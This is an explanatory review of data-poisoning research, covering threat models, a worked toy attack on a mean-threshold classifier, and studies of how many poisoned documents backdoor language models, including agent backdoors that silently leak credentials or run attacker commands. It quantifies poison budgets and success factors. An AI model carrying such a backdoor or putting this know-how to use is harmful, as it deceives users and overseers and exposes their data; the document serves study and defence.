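# Open problems in data poisoning: what attackers control, whether labels can be trusted, and whether attacks work on real systems

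## What data poisoning is and which assumptions an attack rests on

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples before training, and the trained system then misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. Research began in computer security, with systems such as spam filters and malware detectors, and later spread to image classifiers and large language models.

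A *model* is a function that turns an input, such as an email, into an output, such as "spam", using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to fit a collection of examples, the *training set*. In supervised learning, which most poisoning research studies, each example pairs an input with a *label*, the answer the model should give. If the answers are categories, the model is a classifier. D denotes the clean examples and P the poisoned ones. The victim cannot tell them apart and trains on their union, D ∪ P. The *poison count* is |P|, the number of poisoned examples, and the *poisoning rate* is their share of the training set, |P| / (|D| + |P|). If an attacker alters existing examples, P contains the altered examples and D contains the untouched ones.

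Poisoning differs from *evasion*, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input when the model is used. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, notes that poisoning can have lasting effects because it changes the model itself.

Suppose a company wants to keep a rival's emails from reaching a customer. It sends the customer many spam messages that mention the rival's name. When the customer's filter is retrained on that mail, it learns to treat the name as a sign of spam and sends the rival's genuine offers to the spam folder. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) opens with this scenario, which goes back to an attack that Nelson and colleagues described in 2008 against SpamBayes, a filter that scores a message by the words in it. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras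 and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks and defences, an attacker who has seen some of the victim's legitimate mail can copy its vocabulary, and one who has not can use a dictionary of likely words. The attacker doesn't need to break into a computer or falsify a label, because the messages really are spam and the filter learns from them as spam.

Similar incidents have happened outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive language from the people who talked to it, and a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels under an antisemitic caption to corrupt Google's image search. Both cases entered the research literature through press reports. They show that hostile users can get data into a learning system, but give little indication of how much data is needed to corrupt it.

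### Three aims

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers and sorts poisoning attacks into three kinds by the attacker's goal.

An *indiscriminate attack* raises the model's error across inputs generally. If the attacker mislabels enough dogs as parrots and parrots as dogs, the classifier's boundary between them shifts, and it makes mistakes on both. A *targeted attack* changes the output on particular inputs, which the attacker does not modify, without reducing accuracy on other inputs. One such attack makes a speech recognition system misrecognize a particular digit when a particular person says it.

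A *backdoor* is misbehaviour that a model learns in training but shows only when an input contains a *trigger*, a pattern, phrase or object chosen by the attacker. In a well-known example from 2017, Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs but mistakes a stop sign with a small yellow sticker for a speed-limit sign. The attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input. After a single poisoned training run, they can use the backdoor on any stop sign they can put a sticker on. The usual measure for targeted attacks and backdoors is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the poisoned model behaves as the attacker wants.

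Terminology varies between papers, which can mislead readers. Indiscriminate attacks are also called "untargeted" or "availability" attacks, and "integrity attack" covers both targeted attacks and backdoors. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts any attack on the training or fine-tuning of a language model as poisoning, but even its simplest case includes a trigger, so papers on image models would call it a backdoor attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, is an official attempt to standardize the vocabulary.

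Indiscriminate attacks came first. Cinà and colleagues trace them to 2006, when Perdisci, Barreno, Newsome and their co-authors published separate papers in computer security. Theorists had studied learning from corrupted data since the 1980s, but the 2006 papers dealt with attacks on particular security tools and used ad hoc methods fitted to those tools. A general mathematical formulation followed in 2012. Targeted and backdoor attacks did not appear until 2017, by which time most of the research had moved to images.

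### Who trains the model

How an attacker can interfere depends on who trains the model. In *training from scratch*, the victim gathers data from outside sources and uses it to train a model that starts with random parameters. In *fine-tuning*, the victim downloads a model that someone else has trained and adapts it with further data. Often the victim updates only the last stage of the model and freezes the earlier part, which converts the raw input into a numerical representation. In *outsourced training*, the victim gives the data to a third party, who does all the training and returns the model.

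Each setting favours some attacks and excludes others. A dishonest contractor controls everything but must return a model that passes the customer's accuracy check, which rules out ordinary indiscriminate poisoning. The contractor can still do damage that accuracy does not measure. For example, one group of researchers poisoned a model so that its predictions became slower. A backdoor also passes the check easily, because the customer's test inputs do not contain the trigger. In fine-tuning, one family of targeted attacks relies on part of the model staying frozen. The attacker alters an innocent-looking training image until the model's internal representation of it matches that of the target, so the model gives both the same answer. If the victim retrains the frozen part too, the representations no longer match and the attack fails.

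Two newer ways of training models complicate these assumptions. Language models go through pretraining on large amounts of text and then *post-training*, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and an attacker might reach either stage. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Goldblum and colleagues observe that a hostile participant fully controls the data, labels and updates of one device but sees only a small part of the whole.

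### Goal, knowledge and capability

A *threat model* describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. A reported success rate means little without one. Cinà and colleagues subdivide each of these three parts, and more recent surveys such as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still classify attacks in much the same way.

They classify the attacker's goal partly by which property of the system suffers. Integrity suffers if malicious inputs get through while the system otherwise operates normally, availability if legitimate users lose the service, and privacy if the attacker extracts confidential information. They also record whether the attack targets specific inputs or any input, and whether the attacker wants one specific wrong answer or would accept any. An attack that makes the system label one particular dog as a parrot is specific in both respects. Their overview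 chart omits privacy because they knew of no poisoning attack with that aim.

An attacker's knowledge can cover the clean training data, the model (its design, parameters and training procedure) and the inputs on which the model will later run. Earlier work rarely stated whether the attacker knows these inputs, although some attacks depend on it. An attacker who knows all of this has white-box access. Real attackers seldom do, but the assumption gives a worst case for testing defences. Attackers who know less usually collect similar data, train a *surrogate model* to stand in for the victim's, and design the poison against the surrogate, hoping it will also work on the victim's model.

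An attacker's capability covers the setting, the poisoning rate and the changes the attacker can make to each example. In a *label-flip attack*, the attacker changes only the labels. In a *clean-label attack*, every poisoned example carries the label a correct labeller would give it, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) puts both into one scheme, in which the adversary has an allowance ε for changes to inputs and an allowance ν for changes to labels. The adversary can change only inputs when ν is zero and only labels when ε is zero. A stronger adversary may replace whole examples at will.

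Such notation leaves out whether an attacker can produce the poisoned examples as real objects, which matters a great deal in practice. A learning algorithm works in *feature space*, on lists of numbers that software computes from files, photographs and documents. Those objects make up *input space*, which malware researchers call problem space. An attacker who has calculated the ideal list of numbers still has to produce a file that yields it. This is easy for images, since the pixels are already numbers, but can be hard for a program that must still run. A *realisable attack* is one whose poisoned examples can exist in input space, keep their function and reach the training set.

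Researchers disagree about how much control a threat model should give the attacker. Cinà and colleagues criticise attacks that assume control of almost the entire training set, including those by Feng and colleagues and by Fowl and colleagues. They find it unsurprising that such attacks succeed, and consider control of a small fraction of the data more realistic. The criticism is fair for an outsider attacking a production system. It is less so for the method of Fowl and colleagues, because it lets a company that controls all of its own data perturb its images before release so that competitors cannot benefit from training on them.

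*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) also argues that high poisoning rates are realistic. Training data often comes from sensors and industrial equipment that operators buy from a few suppliers, so an attacker can use a single vulnerability to compromise many devices with negligible extra effort. This argument does not apply to a dataset scraped from millions of independent websites. The realistic poisoning rate depends on where a particular system gets its data, so no single figure fits the whole field. The table of attacks in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* calls any rate up to 10 per cent "small", but 10 per cent of a collection of 400 million images would be 40 million.

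### What the two surveys left open

Goldblum and colleagues list 18 open problems, and Cinà and colleagues describe four broader challenges: realistic threat models, attacks that scale to large models, sound evaluation of defences, and defences that handle more than one kind of attack. The list below groups these problems by the assumption or practice they cast doubt on.

- Most attacks presuppose too much knowledge. The attacks on training data alone assume that the attacker knows the whole dataset, and Goldblum's group asks for attacks that work with limited knowledge of the data or even of the task. A benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues had found many attacks weaker than advertised when the victim's architecture, optimiser or data augmentation differed from the original experiment. Clean-label backdoors work best when the surrogate closely matches the victim's design. Cinà's group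 adds that some targeted attacks use the same test image for design and for evaluation, so nobody knows whether they survive a change of lighting.
- The poison is often less discreet than its description. Many "clean-label" images are visibly corrupted. Backdoor attacks also tend to need clean training samples that the attacker may not have.
- Tests under real conditions are scarce. Success with physical triggers varies drastically from one trigger to another, and backdoors planted in a pretrained model failed when the victim fine-tuned all of it. Cinà's group regards the effect of most attacks on production systems as unknown.
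- Strong attacks on models trained from scratch cost a lot of computation, and few researchers had looked at aims between one image and all images, such as errors on one demographic group. Nor had they done much to combine a trigger with evasion.
- Experimental settings differ so much between papers that fair comparison is difficult.
- Defences have gaps of their own. Researchers had tested them mainly on image classification, many need a clean dataset or a costly collection of auxiliary models, and poison that does not look anomalous often gets past them. Protection can also conflict with accuracy and user privacy. It was unclear whether attackers without access to the training process could bypass outlier detection. A *certificate*, a proof that a prediction cannot change if the attacker poisons at most a stated number of training examples, was still far from meaningful at realistic scale.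 For differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each example, the gap between proven and observed protection had no explanation. Cinà's group adds that few studies test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

Many items on this list involve developing better attacks, because a defence is only as credible as the strongest attack it has been tested against, and a weak attack proves little about the danger. If researchers take away the attacker's knowledge and control, published success rates will probably fall, and the literature so far may then overstate the threat. But it may understate the threat if they find subtler methods that need fewer resources.

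The surveys date from 2020 and 2022, and research has since progressed on some of the problems they list. Some recent work still doesn't address others. For example, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (September 2026), which compares two standard attacks, leaves partial attacker knowledge and limited control of the training pipeline to future work.

### One attack under three restrictions

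A classifier simple enough to work through by hand shows how much such assumptions matter. Its inputs are numbers. The clean training set has three examples of class A, at 0, 1 and 2, and three of class B, at 8, 9 and 10. The classifier computes the mean of each class, sets a threshold halfway between them, and labels anything below the threshold A and anything above it B. The means are 1 and 9, so the threshold is 5, which matches the true rule that inputs up to 5 are A and larger ones are B.

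The attacker wants the input 7, which is truly a B, to be classified as A. The attacker knows the data and the method, and can add examples but not remove any. The threshold has to end up above 7, so the two class means must add up to more than 14. They initially add up to 10.

Suppose that no check rejects a point for its value or label. A single point at 21 labeled A is then enough for the attack. It raises the mean of A to (0 + 1 + 2 + 21) / 4 = 6 and the threshold to (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5.

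Now suppose the victim discards values outside the range from 0 to 10. The most damaging example the attacker can still add is a point at 10 with the false label A. With k of these points, the mean of A is (3 + 10k) / (3 + k). One point gives a mean of 3.25 and a threshold of 6.125, and two give a mean of 4.6 and a threshold of 6.8. The attacker needs three points, which give a mean of 5.5 and a threshold of 7.25.

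Suppose next that someone also checks the labels. A point at 10 can no longer pass as an A. The attacker can still add genuine examples of A as far to the right as they go, at 5, and genuine examples of B at 10. With a points of the first sort and b of the second, the means are

mean of A = (3 + 5a) / (3 + a) = 5 − 12 / (3 + a)

mean of B = (27 + 10b) / (3 + b) = 10 − 3 / (3 + b)

The two means sum to more than 14 only if 12 / (3 + a) + 3 / (3 + b) is less than 1. With 21 points, the best split is 15 at 5 and 6 at 10, which gives 12/18 + 3/9 = 1 and a threshold of exactly 7, a tie. A 22nd point breaks the tie, because 15 points at 5 and 7 at 10 give means of 78/18 = 4.33 and 97/10 = 9.7, and a threshold of 7.02.

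| What the victim accepts | Poison | Count | Poisoning rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any value, any label | 21 as A | 1 | 14% | 7.5 |
| Values from 0 to 10, any label | three at 10 as A | 3 | 33% | 7.25 |
| Values from 0 to 10, correct labels | 15 at 5 as A, 7 at 10 as B | 22 | 79% | 7.02 |
| Any value, correct labels | 26 as B | 1 | 14% | 7.125 |

The last row shows that requiring correct labels forces the attacker to add 19 extra points only when the range of values is also restricted. Without that restriction, one correctly labeled example at 26 is enough, because it raises the mean of B to 53/4 = 13.25 and the threshold to 7.125. How much a restriction hinders the attacker depends on which others are in force, so an experiment that relaxes one of them may reveal little about the rest.

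An attack can also depend on knowing the victim's learning method. If the victim uses medians instead of means, the single point at 21 fails because the median of 0, 1, 2 and 21 is 1.5, which moves the threshold only to 5.25. The sets of three and of 22 points still work, although the attacker designed them for means.

These counts are for a training set of only six examples. If each class had 300 clean examples, with the same class means as before, the attacker would need 241 mislabelled points at 10 instead of three, or 2,101 correctly labelled points instead of 22. The poisoning rates hardly change, at 29 and 78 per cent. With no limit on values, one point is still enough, provided it lies beyond 1,205.

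## How much data an attacker needs: a share of the training set or a fixed number of examples

When the toy classifier's training set grew a hundredfold, the attacker needed 80 to 95 times as much poison, unless they could use an arbitrarily extreme value. Researchers studying attacks on language model pretraining long assumed that the poison needed would also grow roughly in proportion to the training data, so they gave the attacker a percentage of the corpus. In 2025 an experiment with 72 models suggested that about 250 documents are enough for one simple backdoor, and that their percentage of the corpus hardly matters. A theorem from 1988 shows that the percentage does matter for indiscriminate attacks, which is compatible with the 2025 result because the two concern different inputs.

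### Adding, altering and removing examples

A poison budget is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker can do with each example. Suppose a spam filter trains on 10,000 emails, 200 of which contain a certain phrase. All 200 are legitimate, and the filter classifies the phrase by the most common label among the emails that contain it.

- An attacker who can only add emails needs 201 spam messages containing the phrase to turn the vote.
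- An attacker who can alter labels needs to change only 101, because each change takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.
- An attacker who can only remove emails can delete all 200. The filter then has no evidence about the phrase and falls back on its default, but deletion alone can't teach it that the phrase is a sign of spam.

Powers also combine. If the attacker deletes 150 of the emails, 51 added ones outvote the rest.

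What an attacker can do to training data depends on their access. Anyone who publishes web pages may be able to add text to a future corpus, while a contractor who labels data can alter it. The company that builds a model can do both. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious builder could poison the entire training set, whereas most research on backdoors has assumed an outside attacker and poisoning rates of 5 per cent or less.

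### Small changes to every example

Some attackers make a tiny change to every example instead of a large change to a few. The methods of Feng and colleagues and of Fowl and colleagues, for example, add a faint pattern to each training image, and the pattern depends on the image's class. The model learns to recognise the pattern because that is easier than recognising what the image shows. Ordinary images lack the pattern, so the model fails on them.

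Faint changes to an image can be enough because they add up across its pixels. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, say between 0 and 1. The attacker fixes a random pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each number. In every dog image they move each number by 0.03 in the direction of its sign, and in every parrot image by 0.03 in the opposite direction. If a detector multiplies each number by its sign and adds up the results, the changes raise the total by about 92 for dogs and lower it by about 92 for parrots. If the original numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total has a standard deviation of only about 14. The two classes therefore lie about 13 standard deviations apart, although no single pixel has changed noticeably. Real pixels resemble their neighbours, so the exact figures would differ, but the changes would still add up.

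The poisoning rate of such an attack is 100 per cent, but its strength depends mainly on how much the attacker may change each example and whether any examples are left unchanged. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the name "unlearnable examples" for such data in 2021, found that the effect faded quickly once they left part of the training set clean, since the model could learn from that part. The method is therefore of little use to an attacker who can plant only a few pages in a web corpus and so has to make large changes to a few examples.

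### Why indiscriminate attacks need a share

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on learning from partly malicious data in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first published in 1988. In their model, each training example is honest with probability 1 − β. Otherwise, the attacker supplies any input and label. The attacker can't choose which honest examples to replace.

Suppose two rules, f and g, agree on every input except z, which f classifies as spam and g as legitimate. Let d be the share of honest inputs equal to z. The attacker always submits z with the wrong label.

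If f is the true rule, a training example is

- z labelled "spam" with probability (1 − β)d, from honest data
- z labelled "legitimate" with probability β, from the attacker.

If g is the true rule, the two probabilities swap. They are equal when

(1 − β)d = β, or d = β / (1 − β).

At that value of d, the training data has the same distribution under both rules, so no learner can tell the rules apart, however much data or computation it has. The trained model still has to give z one label or the other, so under at least one of the rules it is wrong about z with probability at least one half, and its error is then d. Hence no learner can guarantee an error below β / (1 − β).

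For β = 1 per cent, the limit is 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1.01 per cent. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 9,900 are clean, and 100 of those are copies of z. The attacker's 100 copies with the opposite label produce a tie. At β = 10 per cent, the limit is 11.1 per cent. At one third, it reaches 50 per cent, which is no better than a coin toss.

The limit applies to the error a learner can guarantee, and its average error can be lower. A learner that tosses a coin to label z has an average error of half the limit, about 0.5 per cent at β = 1 per cent. The proof also uses an unfavourable task, in which one disputed input has just the right frequency and nothing else in the data helps to settle its label, whereas on many real tasks other examples would help. But a bad learning method can do far worse than the limit, as the classifier based on class means did when a single extreme point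 moved its threshold.

A stronger attacker, who can choose which examples to overwrite, can force a higher limit. If the input z occurs 200 times among 10,000 examples, the attacker can relabel 100 of those and leave its labels tied. This alters 1 per cent of the data, but z makes up 2 per cent of it.

In each case the attacker has to match the evidence from honest examples, which grows with the training set. With 100 malicious examples, the limit is about 1 per cent in a training set of 10,000 and about 0.01 per cent in a training set of a million. An attacker who wants to raise a model's average error therefore needs to control a share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples, at least against a learner that makes good use of the honest data.

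### The experiment with 250 documents

The experiment on backdoors comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues had let the attacker poison 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means more poisoned text. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it is 260 million tokens.

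Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal, makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of data. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

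The backdoor was simple. The model was meant to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

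The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with no visible difference in the attack's effect. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, especially with 500 documents.

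The larger models in this design were also trained on more data. Larger models learn more from each example, and the researchers suggest that this may offset any dilution by clean text. The runs with half and double the usual data help separate the effects of model size and data size, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smaller models.

#### Language switching and further clean training

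Gibberish might be unusually easy to teach, so the researchers also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions. A model updates its parameters after each batch of training examples. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent by changing how many batches contained poisoned examples and how many each of those batches contained. Runs with very different poisoning rates reached similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned examples.

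The number of poisoned examples needed was not perfectly constant, and rose when they made up a larger share of each batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so adding more poisoned examples to a single update helps less. In another test, they took versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway and the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. At the same learning rate, four batches produced a strong backdoor in all three versions, so the clean text they had already seen did not protect them.

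Once a backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and its success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. A backdoor planted with five poisoned batches at the very end of Pythia's 143,000 training batches decayed roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took much longer than the last.

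#### Fine-tuning

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, the language-switching backdoor passed 80 per cent success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples across the same range of clean data.

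For Llama they fitted an equation to the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations fit almost as well, so the formula is best read as a summary of their data. Within the range they studied, an attacker needs about four more examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold.

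The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered far more. For GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering a learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90, with the dataset held at 1,000 examples. The number an attacker needs is therefore fixed with respect to the amount of clean data, but it still depends on how the victim trains the model.

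### Why the two results do not conflict

Kearns and Li's limit concerns average error on ordinary inputs. The attacker in their proof picks an input that appears in honest data and has to outnumber the honest examples of it, but a backdoor attacker can pick a trigger that almost never occurs in honest data. Then d is close to zero, and the attacker has very few honest examples to outnumber, however large the corpus grows.

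The backdoor also adds almost nothing to the average error. When the attacker controls 0.00016 per cent of the data, the theorem limits the added error to about 0.00016 per cent. A model with a working backdoor can stay within that limit because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger.

This explains why clean data does not outvote the poison, but not why the attacker needs 250 documents instead of one. A very simple model gives a possible answer. Suppose a classifier misbehaves when a score s is positive, where

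s = a + v·t

The number t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The parameter a is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and v is the effect of the trigger. Before the attack, v is 0 and a is, say, −10, so the model behaves well.

Under the usual training method (gradient descent on a logistic loss), each example changes v in proportion to t. Clean examples have t = 0, so they don't change v. A poisoned example raises v by at most the learning rate. If the learning rate is 0.05 and a stays at −10, the attacker needs at least 10 / 0.05 = 200 poisoned updates before the trigger can make the score positive, whether there are ten thousand clean examples or ten billion.

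Each poisoned example also raises *a*, which makes the model more likely to misbehave whether or not the trigger is present, and clean examples lower it. If there is too little clean data, the model misbehaves even without the trigger. So in this simple model, the number of poisoned examples determines whether the trigger works, and the ratio of poisoned to clean examples determines whether the trained model behaves well without it.

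This argument is only suggestive for neural networks, because they do not keep a separate parameter for each trigger. Training on clean data can gradually change the shared parameters and disturb what the model learned from the poison, which would fit the slow decay in Pythia. Under the simple model, the number of poisoned examples needed should also be inversely proportional to the learning rate. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, that number fell less than predicted, by a factor of 4.5 when the learning-rate setting rose by a factor of 16.

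If this explanation is right, an attacker who uses a common phrase as the trigger should need to poison a fixed share of the training data, or at least of the documents that contain the phrase. Clean data contains many counterexamples for such a trigger, and their number grows with the corpus. Researchers could test this prediction, but the results from Souly and colleagues don't settle it because they used rare strings as triggers.

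### Later fine-tuning experiments

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data, using a more harmful behaviour. The model is an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the date in its instructions reaches a certain year, it runs an extra command that leaks the user's credentials, without mentioning this in its reply. The attacker is the model's publisher, who controls all of its fine-tuning data.

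They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. At 750, the attack failed even when poisoned examples made up 49 per cent of the data.

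They also grouped the runs by the share of poisoned data:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs with a backdoor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Success rises from 0 to 100 per cent across the table as the poisoned share increases. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude from the dip at 35–45 per cent that success shows no steady trend with share, but this is too strong, because that group has only 17 runs and the dip could easily be chance. Part of the rise must come from the design, because runs with a high share usually also had many poisoned examples. The amount of benign data varied only fourfold, which makes this a much weaker test than the Llama experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

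Every run passed through its data twice, so runs with more data also made more updates. The model made about 97 updates with 750 poisoned and 795 benign examples, and about 261 with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 benign examples. The apparent threshold in the number of examples could therefore partly be a threshold in the amount of training. Success rates also varied widely with the random seed, from 23 to 99.7 per cent across four otherwise identical runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples.

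The share clearly mattered for concealment, as the simple model predicts. Of the 36 successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 produced models that leaked credentials on at most 2 per cent of ordinary requests, meaning those without the trigger. Where poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. With 795 benign examples, the typical successful model leaked credentials on 94 per cent of ordinary requests, which any user would soon notice.

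#### Ten examples among a thousand

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that a much smaller number was enough for a targeted attack without a trigger. In this attack, a model inserts a chosen word or kind of word, such as a country or a year, whenever it performs a particular task, such as writing a poem. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 benign examples and 10 poisoned ones. In the most vulnerable configuration, 11 of the 12 models inserted the chosen content in more than 70 per cent of poems. On unrelated tasks, the content appeared in about 0.5 per cent of outputs on average.

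These figures describe the attacker's best case. Averaged over all 16 configurations, the success rate for poems was 38.8 per cent, and for two story-writing tasks it was 22.0 and 12.3 per cent. The size of the model made no significant difference. Other choices mattered a great deal:

- Naming the target five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubled the success rate.
- Asking for longer texts lowered it, from 33.7 per cent at 100 words to 11.4 per cent at 1,000 words, when each poisoned example named the target once.
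- Updating all of the model's parameters gave a mean success rate of 4.7 per cent, against 43.1 per cent for LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added parameters.

Sun and colleagues think that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and the experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that this alone could explain part of the gap.

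*PoisonForge* can't show whether count or share matters, because the benign data was always the same size and only a small side experiment used more than 10 poisoned examples. Its results do fit the explanation about coverage, since none of the 1,000 benign examples came from the task under attack, so they contained no direct evidence against the poison. The number of examples is also an imprecise measure of how much poison the model sees. Ten examples with five mentions each contain 50 mentions, and the model saw all of them six times during training.

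#### Replications and exceptions

Other fine-tuning studies have found thresholds similar in size. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a backdoor's success rose sharply above about 50 poisoned examples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91 per cent, and the attack worked on models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Only *The 'Sure' Trap* varied the size of the dataset, and only tenfold.

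Results from two other studies are less consistent. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of at least 99 per cent in some attack scenarios, while the rate in others stayed below 8 per cent even with twice the poisoning rate. The model was the same in every scenario, so the difference came from what the attacker was trying to teach it.

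*ToxScreen* (2026) covers models of up to 70 billion parameters and finds no consistent effect of size. A backdoor that stops a model from refusing requests worked well at 8 and 12 billion parameters but poorly at 4 billion and below. A backdoor that changes the output's sentiment worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion but failed at 7 and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B was among the models most susceptible to the first backdoor, yet it resisted a misclassification backdoor that worked on almost all the others, which is hard to attribute to size. Differences in how developers trained the models may matter more, and a number measured on one family of models may not apply to another.

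### A harder behaviour in pretraining

Models easily learn to produce gibberish or switch languages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour during pretraining, in which an agent runs a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appears. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoned up to 0.1 per cent of the text, and then turned the models into agents with clean post-training.

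For one of their two triggers, a rare string, they lowered the amount of poison step by step for the 4-billion-parameter model. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. The document counts for the two higher rates are calculated from their figure for the lowest.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Tasks with at least one success |
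|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment thus had an effect close to zero. These documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so the total amount of poisoned text was similar, at about 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues measured the backdoor only after post-training, which may have weakened it. Each row also comes from a single training run, which may be why the middle row is lower than the last one. Still, an amount of poisoned text that is enough to produce gibberish reliably was not enough to do the same for this behaviour.

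The other trigger was a family of ordinary-looking file paths, and it worked much better. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 92.7 per cent of tasks, and in about half of all single attempts. The share of tasks grew with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion. All three models were trained on the same text, so the extra poison that usually comes with a larger corpus can't explain the increase. Results varied widely between seeds, however, ranging from 24 to 84 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

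Since the corpus always had 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether this behaviour needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus. The number could be constant but much larger than 250, or it could grow with the corpus if the clean text contains many examples of what an agent should do instead.

### What remains untested

The 250-document result covers pretraining up to 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the most advanced models are much larger and often use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. It concludes that the result makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The trends so far give little reason to expect that size alone will protect a model, though *ToxScreen*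 gives reason not to extrapolate them too confidently.

Training length is a larger gap. Souly and colleagues went no further than about 40 tokens per parameter, but developers often train small models on many times that amount to make them cheaper to run. Longer training adds clean data without increasing the model's capacity to learn from a few examples, so any dilution should be easier to see. Hu and colleagues' smallest model received about 167 tokens per parameter and was the least vulnerable, but it differed from the larger models in both size and this ratio, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. Training the same small model separately on 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter, with the same 250 poisoned documents each time, would isolate the effect of training length.

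These experiments also don't cover subtler behaviour. Most of the backdoors produce a fixed output or a uniform change, such as gibberish, German or one particular command. To add a different hidden flaw to each program, a coding assistant would have to learn a skill rather than a single response. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant such behaviour as durably. If models need more examples to learn harder behaviours, 250 is the number needed for one of the easiest.

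## What the attacker must know about the victim's data and model

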